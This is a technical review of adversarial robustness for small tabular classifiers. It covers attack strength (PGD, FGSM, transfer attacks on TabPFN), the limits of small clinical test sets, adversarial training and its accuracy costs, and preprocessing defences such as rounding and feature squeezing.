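| FGSM | – | – | 71.3% |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so PGD could use only a third of the largest budget, 0.30. This seems sufficient to explain the result. Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame the repeated projection back into the box, because they assume that the ten steps add up to the full 0.30. A step of 0.01 is ample for an image budget of 0.005 but too small for the budgets common on tabular data.

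They recommend a step size equal to the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps. This lets an attack that starts from the original row reach the limit of the budget, but an attack that starts from a random point can fall short. Scholten's rule, which doubles the step size, is therefore safer.

With suitable steps, PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, though on a small network it may not do much better. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports success rates of 18.58% for FGSM and 18.64% for PGD on a small network at a strength of 0.3. The two attacks gave identical results for logistic regression, as they should, since FGSM is already exact there. Running both on logistic regression is therefore an easy way to check that the attack code works.

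Another warning sign is an attack that succeeds less often as the budget grows. A larger box contains every row in the smaller one, so true robustness cannot rise. He et al. saw attack success fall in this way for a transformer network on the Wisconsin data and suggest gradient masking as one possible cause.

### TabPFN and transfer attacks

Scholten's TabPFN results on the Wisconsin data show how large the error can be. Rows crafted against logistic regression fooled TabPFN far more often than direct PGD did. Using rows crafted against one model to fool another is called a transfer attack. Scholten also crafted rows against a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its plane as far as possible from both classes.

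Between 92% and 97% of the rows that fooled either linear model also fooled TabPFN. The table compares TabPFN's apparent robust accuracy under direct PGD with the upper bound implied by the rows crafted on the SVM. The last column accounts for the three patients whom TabPFN misclassified without an attack.

| Budget (standard deviations) | Direct PGD on TabPFN | At most, after transfer from the SVM |
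|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 9% |

At a budget of 0.5, logistic regression kept 30%, so nearly all of TabPFN's apparent advantage came from the direct attack's failure. Extra random restarts helped PGD more than extra steps did, but Scholten's strongest direct attack was still weaker than the transfer attacks. In the opposite direction, only 58% to 79% of the rows crafted on TabPFN fooled logistic regression.

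On synthetic tables with five features, the choice of attack reversed the robustness ranking of TabPFN and a small neural network. TabPFN looked more robust under FGSM with larger budgets, but it was more vulnerable under PGD up to a budget of about 0.7.

The transfer pattern does not hold on every dataset. Scholten repeated the test on four more, using only FGSM to save computing time. On Spambase, a table of emails with 1,151 test cases, more than 96% of the rows crafted on logistic regression fooled TabPFN at every budget. On a sonar table and a radar table, only about half did at a budget of 0.25, but at 1.0 the share rose to 100% for sonar and 85% for radar. On the radar data, transfer worked about equally well in both directions. On a table of survival after surgery, the attack on logistic regression succeeded in at most seven of 77 cases, too few to estimate a transfer rate. TabPFN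 looked like the less robust model there under direct attacks.

None of these attacks enforced feature constraints, so some of the altered Wisconsin rows probably describe nuclei that couldn't exist. The experiment shows that direct PGD missed adversarial rows inside the permitted box, but it doesn't measure how robust TabPFN is to realistic changes.

### What 114 patients can tell

He and colleagues tested their models on 114 rows of the Wisconsin data, so each patient accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Their small network scored 97.4% (111 of 114). The 95% confidence interval is 92.5% to 99.1%, using Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 100%.

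Suppose a defended network classifies 109 of the same patients correctly, or 95.6%. The accuracy cost is two patients, or 1.8 percentage points. Because both networks saw the same patients, the comparison should be paired, and only the patients on whom they disagree provide information about which is better. Suppose the undefended network alone is right on b = 3 patients and the defended network alone is right on c = 1.

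McNemar's exact test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the two networks were equally accurate, a split of four disagreements at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur with probability 10/16, so p = 0.63. With n patients, an approximate 95% interval for the accuracy cost is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

which gives 1.8 ± 3.4 points, or from −1.7 to 5.2. The data are compatible with a defence that slightly improves accuracy and with one that misclassifies an extra patient in every 20.

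The smallest accuracy difference for which this test gives p below 0.05 is six patients, with one network right and the other wrong on all six. With 114 test cases, that is a loss of 5.3 percentage points. If the networks disagreed on 4% of patients, a study would need about 780 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of two points, which is more than the 569 cases in the whole Wisconsin dataset.

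Even a significant result would apply only to two particular trained networks. Training again from different random weights, or splitting the data differently, could easily change the number of correctly classified patients by one or two. To compare training methods, a study needs several runs of each.

Sampling error is a minor concern when an attack causes a large drop in robust accuracy. For example, PGD at a budget of 0.25 flipped 39 of logistic regression's 137 correct predictions. Sampling error matters much more when measuring the accuracy cost, which is often only a few points.

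### The minimum to report

A credible evaluation of a small tabular network should report at least the following:

- the dataset, the number of features, the number of test cases in each class, and how the developers scaled the features;
- the norm and the budget, with the budget converted to ordinary units for each feature (for example, 0.2 mmol/L of potassium);
- the feature constraints, the share of altered rows that satisfy them, and whether invalid rows count as failed attacks;
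- results from PGD with its step size, number of steps and restarts, from a search that uses no gradients, and from rows crafted on logistic regression, counting a case as robust only if it survives all of them;
- robust accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough that almost every attack should succeed;
- the clean accuracy of the defended and undefended models on the same cases, with the number of patients that each model alone got right, a confidence interval for the difference, and the spread over repeated training runs;
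- the accuracy of logistic regression and, if an attacker can change only some features, of a model that ignores them.

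## What does adversarial training gain and cost on small tabular networks?

Adversarial training, which trains the network on rows perturbed by an attack, is the standard defence against FGSM, PGD and similar attacks. On tabular data, results range from a large gain in robustness with almost no loss of accuracy to a network that makes the same prediction for every patient.

### Training on the worst case

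Ordinary training searches for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the rows as recorded. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, minimises the average of the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training rows. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Neither has an exact solution for a typical network, so the program alternates between them.

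1. Take a small batch of training rows.
2. Run PGD on each row against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered rows, with the original labels.
4. Change the weights by one gradient step that lowers this loss, treating the altered rows as fixed.
5. Discard the altered rows, which matched weights that have now changed, and go on to the next batch.

Ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations per batch, so training takes about eleven times as long. It still takes little compute for a network with a few thousand weights trained on a few hundred rows.

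For logistic regression, whose worst change in score is known exactly, the inner maximum has a formula:

worst loss = log(1 + exp(−ys + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …))).

The earlier patient has a score of 1.0 with weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5. If ε is 0.2, an attacker can lower that score to 0.5, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47. Adversarial training can reduce this worst-case loss by separating the classes better or by shrinking the weights. If a typical ill patient lies m standard deviations above the midpoint between the classes on some feature, each unit of weight on that feature raises the patient's margin by m but lets the attacker lower it by ε. If the features are independent, training therefore gives no weight to a feature with m below ε, even though that feature would help on unaltered patients.

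### TRADES

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), gives accuracy and stability separate terms. Its loss for one row is

L(x, y) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the recorded row. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack moves the predicted risk. If the predicted risk is p before the attack and q after it, the divergence is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p = q.

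The weight β sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for stability. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. As β grows, a stable output matters more than a correct one, until the best network returns the same risk for everybody. For the patient above, the attack lowers the predicted risk from 73% to 62%, a divergence of 0.026, so the total loss is 0.34 at β = 1 and 0.47 at β = 6.

The second term doesn't use the label, so it rewards a stable prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Its gradient is zero at the original row, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the attack must start from a slightly shifted row. Zhang's team tested TRADES on images, and the tabular results below all come from versions of the simpler min-max loss.

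### How large a budget?

In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) studied the perturbation budget with most other training choices removed. Their networks have one hidden layer, and each hidden unit applies 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47, a smooth approximation to ReLU, to its weighted sum z. The score is then a quadratic function of the inputs, whose minimum inside a ball can be computed exactly. The whole min-max problem becomes convex, so any minimum the solver reaches is the best one, and the result doesn't depend on a learning rate or a random start.

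One study used an older Wisconsin breast cancer dataset with nine features, each graded from 1 to 10, instead of the diagnostic set with 30 measurements. It trained networks against input changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance and tested them with FGSM attacks under the infinity norm.

| Attack budget | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
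| 0.6 | 67.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 44.3% | 82.1% |
| 0.8 | 27.9% | 78.6% |
| 0.9 | 15.0% | 76.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 140 rows, of which each network misclassified one without an attack. At a budget of 0.9, the adversarially trained network classified 86 more rows correctly, far too many to be chance. This gain may still overstate its robustness, because PGD might find errors that FGSM missed.

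With nine features, the corners of a box with ε = 0.5 lie exactly 1.5 from its centre, so training covered every change permitted at that budget. Yet the defended network did no better than the undefended one at ε = 0.5, and did better only at larger budgets. The experiment's description omits the scale of the budgets. A budget of 0.9 is less than one grade on the original scale, but would be 0.9 standard deviations if the features were standardised.

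On Ionosphere, a table of radar signals with 34 features, clean accuracy was 80.3% with the defence and 83.1% without it. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 71 rows, so the 2.8-point drop amounts to two rows. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25, the defended network classified 64.8% of rows correctly and the undefended one 52.1%, a difference of nine rows.

Kuelbs and colleagues then varied the training radius on the Wisconsin data. Up to a radius of about 1.5, robustness rose while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Above 2.3, the network assigned every case to the larger class. Once the balls around training rows of opposite classes overlap, no network can classify every point in both correctly. With enough overlaps, a constant prediction gives the lowest worst-case loss.

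A developer can check for this limit before training by measuring the distance from each row to the nearest row of the other class. If two such rows are 2 apart, their perturbation balls overlap at any radius above 1. If the classes mix freely, some pairs will overlap at any useful radius, so the relevant measure is the number of overlapping pairs.

### Attack steps, clean rows and stopping

The attack used in training should be able to reach the edge of the budget, or the network will train against weaker attacks than it will face. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) used ten PGD steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.05, which matches Scholten's rule. The network had hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units and was trained on standardised credit data. Without a defence, the attacks lowered its AUC of 0.735 by about a tenth. (AUC is the probability that the model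 scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Baviskar reports that adversarial training raised both the clean and the attacked AUC. This is one network on one dataset, with a small budget, but a rise in clean AUC is plausible there because adversarial training shrinks the weights, which also reduces overfitting.

Many developers train on a mix of attacked and clean rows. The mix mattered in a fraud-detection study by Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Their model used boosted decision trees with about 250 features, so it was neither small nor a neural network, but the training loop was broadly the same. They trained it on online card payments, 1.2% of which were fraudulent.

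A fraudster can change the amount, time, card or location of a payment, but the model's inputs are mostly quantities calculated from these. The attack therefore changed the raw values and recalculated the rest. For example, reducing a payment from 100 to 50 lowered the card's total for the past hour from 1,200 to 1,150. Each change had a cost, such as 4 for a false location and 49 for a new card, and the attack's total cost had to stay within a budget.

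Melo and colleagues attacked only 5% of the fraudulent training rows, because attacking a larger share made the model robust sooner but lowered clean performance and left the final robustness similar. Adversarial training lowered clean performance by about 1% on the validation data and by 4% to 7% on later payments held out for testing, with the largest drop from training on the most aggressive attacks. These percentages refer to the AUC among thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, not to accuracy. The defence prevented a loss of about 30% under moderate attacks, while the strongest attacks reduced the undefended model to guessing.

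Adversarial training can run too long, because a network with more weights than rows can memorise the altered rows too. The usual remedy is to attack a validation set at intervals and keep the weights with the highest accuracy under attack. Clean validation accuracy is the wrong measure to use because it may peak before the network has become robust. On a small table, accuracy under attack is also noisy, so the chosen stopping point depends partly on luck, and repeating the split several times is safer.

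### Five network designs on five tables

In the largest comparison, *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained five network designs on five tables, with and without adversarial training. They trained each combination on the real rows alone and with synthetic rows added from each of six generators, which gives 70 networks per table. They attacked each network with CAA, the combined gradient and genetic search, again with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

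The headline accuracies in this benchmark are again sensitivities, for bad loans, phishing sites and patients who died. The appendix gives the overall accuracy and the AUC for the same networks. Each cell in the table below shows the value without adversarial training, then with it, using real rows only.

| Data and network | Clean sensitivity, % | Sensitivity under CAA, % | Overall clean accuracy, % | Clean AUC |
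|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 64.1 → 62.8 | 0.719 → 0.716 |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 63.3 → 59.0 | 0.717 → 0.711 |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 64.5 → 65.1 | 0.714 → 0.713 |
| Credit, STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 64.6 → 78.8 | 0.709 → 0.679 |
| Credit, TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 65.6 → 79.9 | 0.722 → 0.656 |
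| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 → 95.2 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 94.5 → 93.3 | 0.984 → 0.977 |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 94.6 → 70.0 | 0.986 → 0.947 |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 75.5 → 77.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 81.0 → 79.4 | 0.874 → 0.869 |
| Intensive care, STG | 77.7 → 62.6 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 78.2 → 87.5 | 0.866 → 0.865 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.8 → 98.4 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 77.7 → 10.4 | 0.870 → 0.835 |

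(For the undefended STG network on intensive care, the benchmark's summary gives 50.3% under attack, but its detailed results give 63.8%. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports 63.6% for the same network.)

Only the credit table, with its 28 features, is within the low-dimensional range, since even the phishing table has 63.

Adversarial training gave its best result with RLN on the credit data, where sensitivity under attack rose from zero to 63.0% and clean sensitivity rose slightly. But the defended network also flagged more good loans, about 39% of them instead of 37%, so overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The AUC, which measures how well the network ranks loans by risk, barely changed. TabTransformer showed the same pattern with larger changes, as its clean sensitivity rose by 4.4 points and its overall accuracy fell by 4.3.

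If we looked only at sensitivity, robustness would seem to have come with no loss of accuracy, or even a gain, in both cases. But because no good loans were attacked, a network that simply flags more loans of both kinds also looks more robust on this measure.

Overall accuracy is no more reliable. After adversarial training, TabNet approved every loan and was still 79.9% accurate, because about 80% of the loans were repaid. STG's accuracy rose by 14 points because it had nearly stopped flagging bad loans. On the intensive care data, where 9% of the patients died, TabNet instead flagged almost everyone, which gave it a sensitivity of 98.4% but an overall accuracy of 10.4%.

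### Why some networks collapsed

A network that always makes the same prediction is perfectly robust, because no change to the inputs affects its output. If both classes are weighted equally, always predicting a 50% risk gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, with or without an attack. Adversarial training keeps the network informative only if some set of weights has a lower loss than this under attack.

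If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUC of 0.72 on the credit data corresponds to a clean loss of about 0.61. An attack that adds just 0.08 to that loss makes the network no better than a constant prediction. On the phishing data, the same calculation gives a clean loss below 0.2, so an attack would have to add much more.

Collapse isn't inevitable on credit data, since RLN and TabTransformer kept most of their sensitivity under the same attack. Informative and robust weights existed for those designs, and training probably failed to find them for TabNet and STG. TabNet also collapsed on the botnet table, where its sensitivity fell from 96.0% to 0.2%. Simonetto and colleagues repeated each attack five times, but apparently on a single trained network, since the clean results are identical across the repeats. Training from another random start might have avoided some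 of the failures or caused new ones.

Some of the damage is only a downward shift in predicted risks relative to the cutoff. STG's AUC on intensive care was 0.866 before the defence and 0.865 after, so the network ranked patients by risk about as well as before. The shift reduced its sensitivity to 62.6% and raised its specificity, the share of survivors it classified correctly, from about 78% to 90%. Lowering the cutoff would probably restore the sensitivity, but it would also change how far each patient lies from the cutoff, so the developer would have to measure robustness again.

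### Adding synthetic rows

Adversarial training teaches a network to predict the right label throughout a region around each row, which takes more data than getting it right at one point. Extra rows might therefore help, and a generator can produce any number of them. The benchmark's generators produced 100 synthetic rows for each real one. Each training batch held equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and the attack altered half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones.

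The synthetic rows fixed one of the collapsed networks, STG. They came from TVAE, a network that compresses real rows and generates similar ones from the compressed form. With these rows, STG's sensitivity on the credit data was 68.9% without an attack and 67.8% under CAA. Its overall accuracy was 62.5%, two points below the undefended network's. VIME's sensitivity under attack also rose, from 10.4% to 66.1%.

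The same rows raised RLN's accuracy under attack only from 63.0% to 64.3%, and the other five generators lowered it. It fell to 32.0% with GOGGLE, which models the dependencies between features as a graph. Without adversarial training, RLN's accuracy under attack on this table stayed at or below 0.5% with every generator.

Some of the apparent gains come from flagging more cases. VIME reached 76.8% under attack with rows from CTGAN, a generator trained to fool a network that tries to detect fakes, but it also flagged 53% of the good loans, and its overall accuracy was 53.5%. On the credit data, Simonetto and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between clean and robust results after adversarial training, compared with 0.15 after ordinary training. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a collapsed network scores near 0% or near 100% on both measures.

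Cutmix builds a new row by taking half its features from each of two rows of the same class. It is reported as the most frequent winner among the generators, but it never has the highest sensitivity under attack in the detailed results with adversarial training. No generator is a safe default, so a developer would have to test several on their own table.

### Categories and robust embeddings

PGD moves in small steps, so it can't change a categorical feature such as email provider from one value to another. Search attacks can, but they take 1 to 10 seconds per row, which is too slow for adversarial training because it attacks every row many times. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, avoid this problem by letting the attack use mixtures of categories during training.

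Suppose a column can hold Hotmail, Yahoo or EarthLink, coded as three numbers, and a row has Hotmail, coded as (1, 0, 0). A gradient step might give (0.9, 0.6, −0.1). The attack moves this to the nearest valid mixture, (0.65, 0.35, 0), which has no negative numbers and sums to 1. If a Yahoo address costs a fraudster $0.12, this mixture costs 0.35 × $0.12, or about 4 cents. If the total cost exceeds the budget, the attack reduces the change before taking the next step. An EarthLink address costs about $50, so a fraudster with $10 can't move far toward EarthLink. No real customer matches these mixtures, but they give the training loop a usable gradient, and the final test searches over real categories.

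The network's first layer turns each category into an embedding, a short list of numbers that the later layers take as input. Training alternates between fitting the later layers on clean rows and fitting the embeddings on attacked rows. Categories that a fraudster can swap cheaply tend to end up close together. The program then merges the closest embeddings, so a later model can't distinguish those categories.

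Because the protection is in the embeddings, other models can use them without being adversarially trained themselves. Kireev and colleagues fed them to tree-based models on three fraud datasets, which they had balanced so that guessing scores 50%. They chose fraud over subjects such as breast cancer, which they consider a poor test because patients have no reason to cheat and no way to alter a doctor's images. LightGBM and CatBoost in the table are both boosted-tree models.

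| Data, attacker's budget and model | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Share attacked at which the defence breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, $10, LightGBM | 81.2 → 79.3 | 53.9 → 78.5 | 7% |
| Bank accounts, $1, LightGBM | 74.1 → 68.1 | 49.2 → 67.5 | 25% |
| Simulated purchases, $100, LightGBM | 83.1 → 79.6 | 69.9 → 72.5 | 57% |
| Simulated purchases, $100, CatBoost | 83.3 → 79.7 | 71.7 → 71.9 | 95% |

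The last column shows the share of cases that must be under attack before a defence reduces total errors, treating all errors as equally bad. If a defence lowers accuracy by c points and raises robustness by g points, that share is c/(c + g). On card payments, it is 1.9/(1.9 + 24.6), or 7%. For CatBoost on the simulated purchases, the defence lowers accuracy by 3.6 points and raises robustness by only 0.2, so it reduces total errors only if nearly every case is under attack.

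With robust embeddings, a random forest on the card payments had an accuracy of 81.0% both on clean data and under attack. Without them, its accuracy was 83.6% on clean data and 48.0% under attack. A model without the changeable features, the baseline that Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso proposed, would also lose no accuracy under attack, so the forest still has to be more accurate than that baseline to show that the embeddings help.

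### Defending a model through its context

TabPFN and similar foundation models take the labelled rows of the user's table as context and predict a new row's label in one pass, without updating their weights. A developer can therefore either adversarially train the weights or keep them fixed and change the context.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests both on TabPFNv2 and on TabICL, a model of the same kind. To change the context, the program splits the labelled rows into five parts. It attacks one part while the model uses the other four as context, puts the altered rows back with their correct labels, and moves on to the next part. After up to 20 rounds, the context consists largely of rows that once fooled the model. Every attack starts from the original row, so the changes don't build up beyond the training budget of 0.3. The test attack has a budget of 0.5.

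Adversarial training with CAA raised TabPFNv2's sensitivity under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% on the credit data, from 30.8% to 51.5% on intensive care and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing. Its overall clean accuracy fell by 0.6, 0.4 and 1.1 points, respectively. TabICL gained about as much on the credit and intensive care data and more on phishing, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points. These accuracy losses are among the smallest measured on these tables for the protection gained, though the adversarially trained TabTransformer still did much better on the credit data, at about 70%.

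Retraining the weights helped far less, with 12.0% for TabPFNv2 on the credit data. The learning rate was only 10⁻⁶, so the weights may have barely changed, and a higher rate might have worked better.

The result depended heavily on the attack used in training. When the program altered the context with CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% sensitivity on phishing under CAPGD but only 25.9% under the full CAA, almost the same as with no defence. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have seen just the 94.7%. Even the CAA figures may be too high, since they come from 100 rounds of the genetic search, and going from 50 rounds to 200 more than halved the undefended models' sensitivity on phishing.

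### When the cost is small, moderate or ruinous

Adversarial training reduces accuracy very little when the classes lie further apart than the attacker can reach. The older Wisconsin data meet this condition up to an attack radius of about 1.5, and the phishing data come close. On the phishing data, adversarial training raised VIME's sensitivity under attack from 49.5% to 69.8% and lowered its overall accuracy from 92.8% to 92.5%. A drop of 0.3 percentage points is too small to detect on most clinical datasets.

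Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy by roughly 2 to 7 points when the classes overlap or when the features an attacker can change are informative. Credit and fraud data meet both conditions, and many clinical prediction tasks are probably more like them than like the Wisconsin tables. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often altered rows occur. If they make up 1% of cases, a gain of 60 points in robust accuracy offsets a loss of only 0.6 points in clean accuracy. A hospital where tampering is rare would therefore need a defence that lowers clean accuracy much less than one used by a bank under constant attack, unless the errors caused by tampering are far more harmful than ordinary ones.

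Adversarial training severely reduces accuracy when the perturbation budget exceeds the gap between the classes, or when the network learns to give every case the same answer although a better solution exists. A developer can easily detect this by checking the share of cases the defended network flags, the sensitivity and specificity together, and the AUC. If the share flagged is near 0% or 100%, a smaller budget, another random start or a different network design may fix the problem. If the AUC has not dropped and only the balance between sensitivity and specificity has changed, a new cutoff may be enough.

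## Does preprocessing the inputs protect a tabular network?

Preprocessing alters or checks each row before it enters the network. Unlike adversarial training, it does not change the network's weights, so a developer can add it to a model already in use. It often stops attacks that were designed for the unprotected network, but an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, usually succeeds.

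### Rounding values into bins

Rounding moves each value to the nearest point on a coarse grid. On a grid of 0.5 mmol/L, for example, potassium values of 4.1 and 4.2 both become 4.0. This is meant to erase an attacker's small change by rounding the original and altered values to the same grid point.

Suppose the bins have width b and the values are spread evenly and independently within them. If an attack shifts a feature by ε in one direction, and ε is smaller than b, the feature crosses an edge with probability ε/b. The chance that none of d features changes bin is

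(1 − ε/b)ᵈ.

If ε is a fifth of the bin width, the chance that no feature in a row changes bin is 17% with 8 features and 0.1% with 30. With 30 features, about six change bin in a typical row.

A feature that crosses a bin edge moves by a whole bin width b, which here is five times the attacker's shift ε. It crosses with probability ε/b, so its expected shift is still ε, and the average damage to a linear score is the same as without rounding. Rounding only makes the damage uneven, protecting some patients and exposing others to larger changes in their scores.

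If the earlier model, with weights 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, has a constant of −0.375, a patient with standardised values of 0.55, −0.55 and 0.55 has a score of 1.0. An attacker must move every feature by more than 0.4 to flip the class. If the developer rounds to whole standard deviations, the values become 1, −1 and 1, and the score rises to 2.1. The attacker can then flip the class by moving each original value by just 0.1, to 0.45, −0.45 and 0.45, because all three round to zero and the score drops to −0.4. Only about one patient in 1,000 has all three values this close to a rounding boundary on the side the attacker needs. For 73% of patients, the same attack changes none of the rounded values.

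Wider bins protect more rows but discard more information, which matters most near diagnostic thresholds. A fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more is a standard criterion for diabetes. A bin from 120 to 140 treats 121 and 139 alike, although only the second meets the criterion. The developer could put an edge at 126, but then a change from 127 to 125, within ordinary day-to-day variation, moves the patient into a different bin. Coarse values don't always reduce accuracy much, though. Networks trained on the whole-number grades of the older Wisconsin table were still 99.3% accurate.

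### Feature squeezing and the attacks that defeated it

*Feature Squeezing* made rounding a well-known defence for images in 2017. Rounding each pixel in images of handwritten digits to black or white raised accuracy averaged over ten attacks from 13% to 63%, and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, rounding to 16 levels per colour raised accuracy under attack from 2% to 45% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.1%.

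Digit images suit this defence unusually well. Most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a pixel in the top or bottom fifth of the range stays on the same side of the midpoint if an attacker moves it by 0.3. Laboratory values tend to cluster in the middle. If a developer splits a normally distributed feature at its mean, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations moves 12% of patients across the cut. With 30 independent features, only 2% of rows would keep all their binary values.

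*Feature Squeezing* recommends a detector rather than rounding alone. The network classifies both the original image and squeezed versions of it, and the system rejects the image if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. In tests against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of legitimate images, the best detectors caught 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on two sets of photographs.

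He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks that fooled the network on every digit they tried, even with rounding to black and white. Rounding did make the attacks more conspicuous, raising the average Euclidean change they needed from 1.38 to 3.86 on the digits, and from 0.21 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 with eight levels per colour. The attacks also evaded the combined detector on every image.

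With a stricter threshold, the same attack evaded the detector in *Feature Squeezing* on 68% of digits, but on only 1% when changes were clipped to 0.3 per pixel. The 1% may be too low, because the attack searched without a limit and the changes were clipped afterward, which is a weaker test than searching within the limit from the start.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) strengthened standard attacks until nearly all of them evaded the detector. On digits, this required changing some pixels by almost their full range, so the result doesn't show whether the attacks would work under a small infinity-norm budget. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time with changes limited to 0.07 per pixel.

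*RobEns* (Alkadi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail, 2024) tested rounding on three tabular network-traffic datasets with 31, 45 and 61 features. It rounded values to 32 levels between 0 and 1, about 0.03 apart. Rounding alone helped only slightly against adversarial rows crafted on a substitute model. This is unsurprising for FGSM, because its budget of 0.1 spans three bins, so every feature it shifts changes bin.

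Rounding worked better against ZOO and HopSkipJump, probably because these attacks look for the smallest change that flips the class, so the altered rows end up just across the boundary, where rounding can move them back. An attacker who expected rounding could move the rows slightly further past it. All the attacks were black-box, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows the bin edges. When Alkadi and colleagues combined rounding with adversarial training, their small network's clean accuracy fell from 84% to 79% on one dataset and stayed at 99% on the other two.

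### How an attacker handles a step with no gradient

Rounding causes gradient masking, because ordinary PGD finds a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attacker has several ways around it.

- Compute gradients on the network without the rounding step, and check after each move whether the rounded row fools the full system. He, Wei and colleagues did this from several random starting points.
- Give each feature a set of probabilities, one for each bin, and adjust those by gradient. Probabilities can change smoothly even though bins can't. This method, called Gumbel-Softmax, also fooled the network on every digit, but with larger changes.
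- Use a search that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack or MOEVA, or craft the rows on logistic regression and transfer them.

On a small table with rounded inputs, an attacker can often try every rounded row within reach. If ε is less than half the bin width, each feature can reach at most one neighbouring bin, so eight features allow at most 2⁸ = 256 rounded rows. With 30 features and ε at a fifth of the bin width, about 12 features can reach a neighbouring bin, which gives around 4,000 rows. A computer can run all of them through a small network in well under a second. The developer can run the same search to determine exactly which test cases are safe, so reporting only a failed PGD attack is hard to justify for a small network with rounded inputs.

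### Smoothing needs neighbours

Another image defence is the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. This removes isolated specks because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

The columns of a table have no natural order, so it is arbitrary which ones are adjacent. Suppose adjacent columns hold age, potassium and heart rate, with standardised values of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0. The median filter changes potassium from −1.2 to 0.5, turning a low result into an above-average one. If the developer orders the columns differently, potassium can get a different value. Non-local smoothing, which averages similar patches of an image, also has no obvious equivalent for a table.

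Le, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach*, tested a median filter on tabular data, though they acknowledged that it has no spatial meaning there. Their full defence combined the filter with adversarial training, an average over several models and an anomaly detector. The two datasets cover traffic from internet-connected devices (83 features) and web traffic (85 features), so both are wider than a typical clinical table. Each cell shows accuracy without the defence, then with it.

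| Data and model | Clean accuracy, % | Mean accuracy over six perturbations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Device traffic, residual network | 98.7 → 98.0 | 94.4 → 97.0 |
| Device traffic, TabNet | 97.9 → 76.7 | 91.1 → 76.5 |
| Device traffic, XGBoost | 99.5 → 77.5 | 56.2 → 77.1 |
| Web traffic, residual network | 97.8 → 96.3 | 76.0 → 86.1 |
| Web traffic, TabNet | 88.7 → 54.2 | 48.3 → 53.1 |
| Web traffic, XGBoost | 98.3 → 55.9 | 41.1 → 54.5 |

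Only two of the six perturbations, FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.15 standard deviations, are designed to push inputs in a harmful direction. The others add random noise, blank out features or swap them, so the last column overstates adversarial robustness.

The filter seems to have caused most of the large accuracy losses. When Le and colleagues tested different filter widths, filtering lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 78% on the device data, and from about 98% to between 45% and 56% on the web data. XGBoost with adversarial training alone kept nearly all its clean accuracy on the web data and scored about 92% under attack, compared with 54.5% for the full defence. It is unclear why the residual network, a network with shortcuts between layers, tolerated the full defence much better than the other models.

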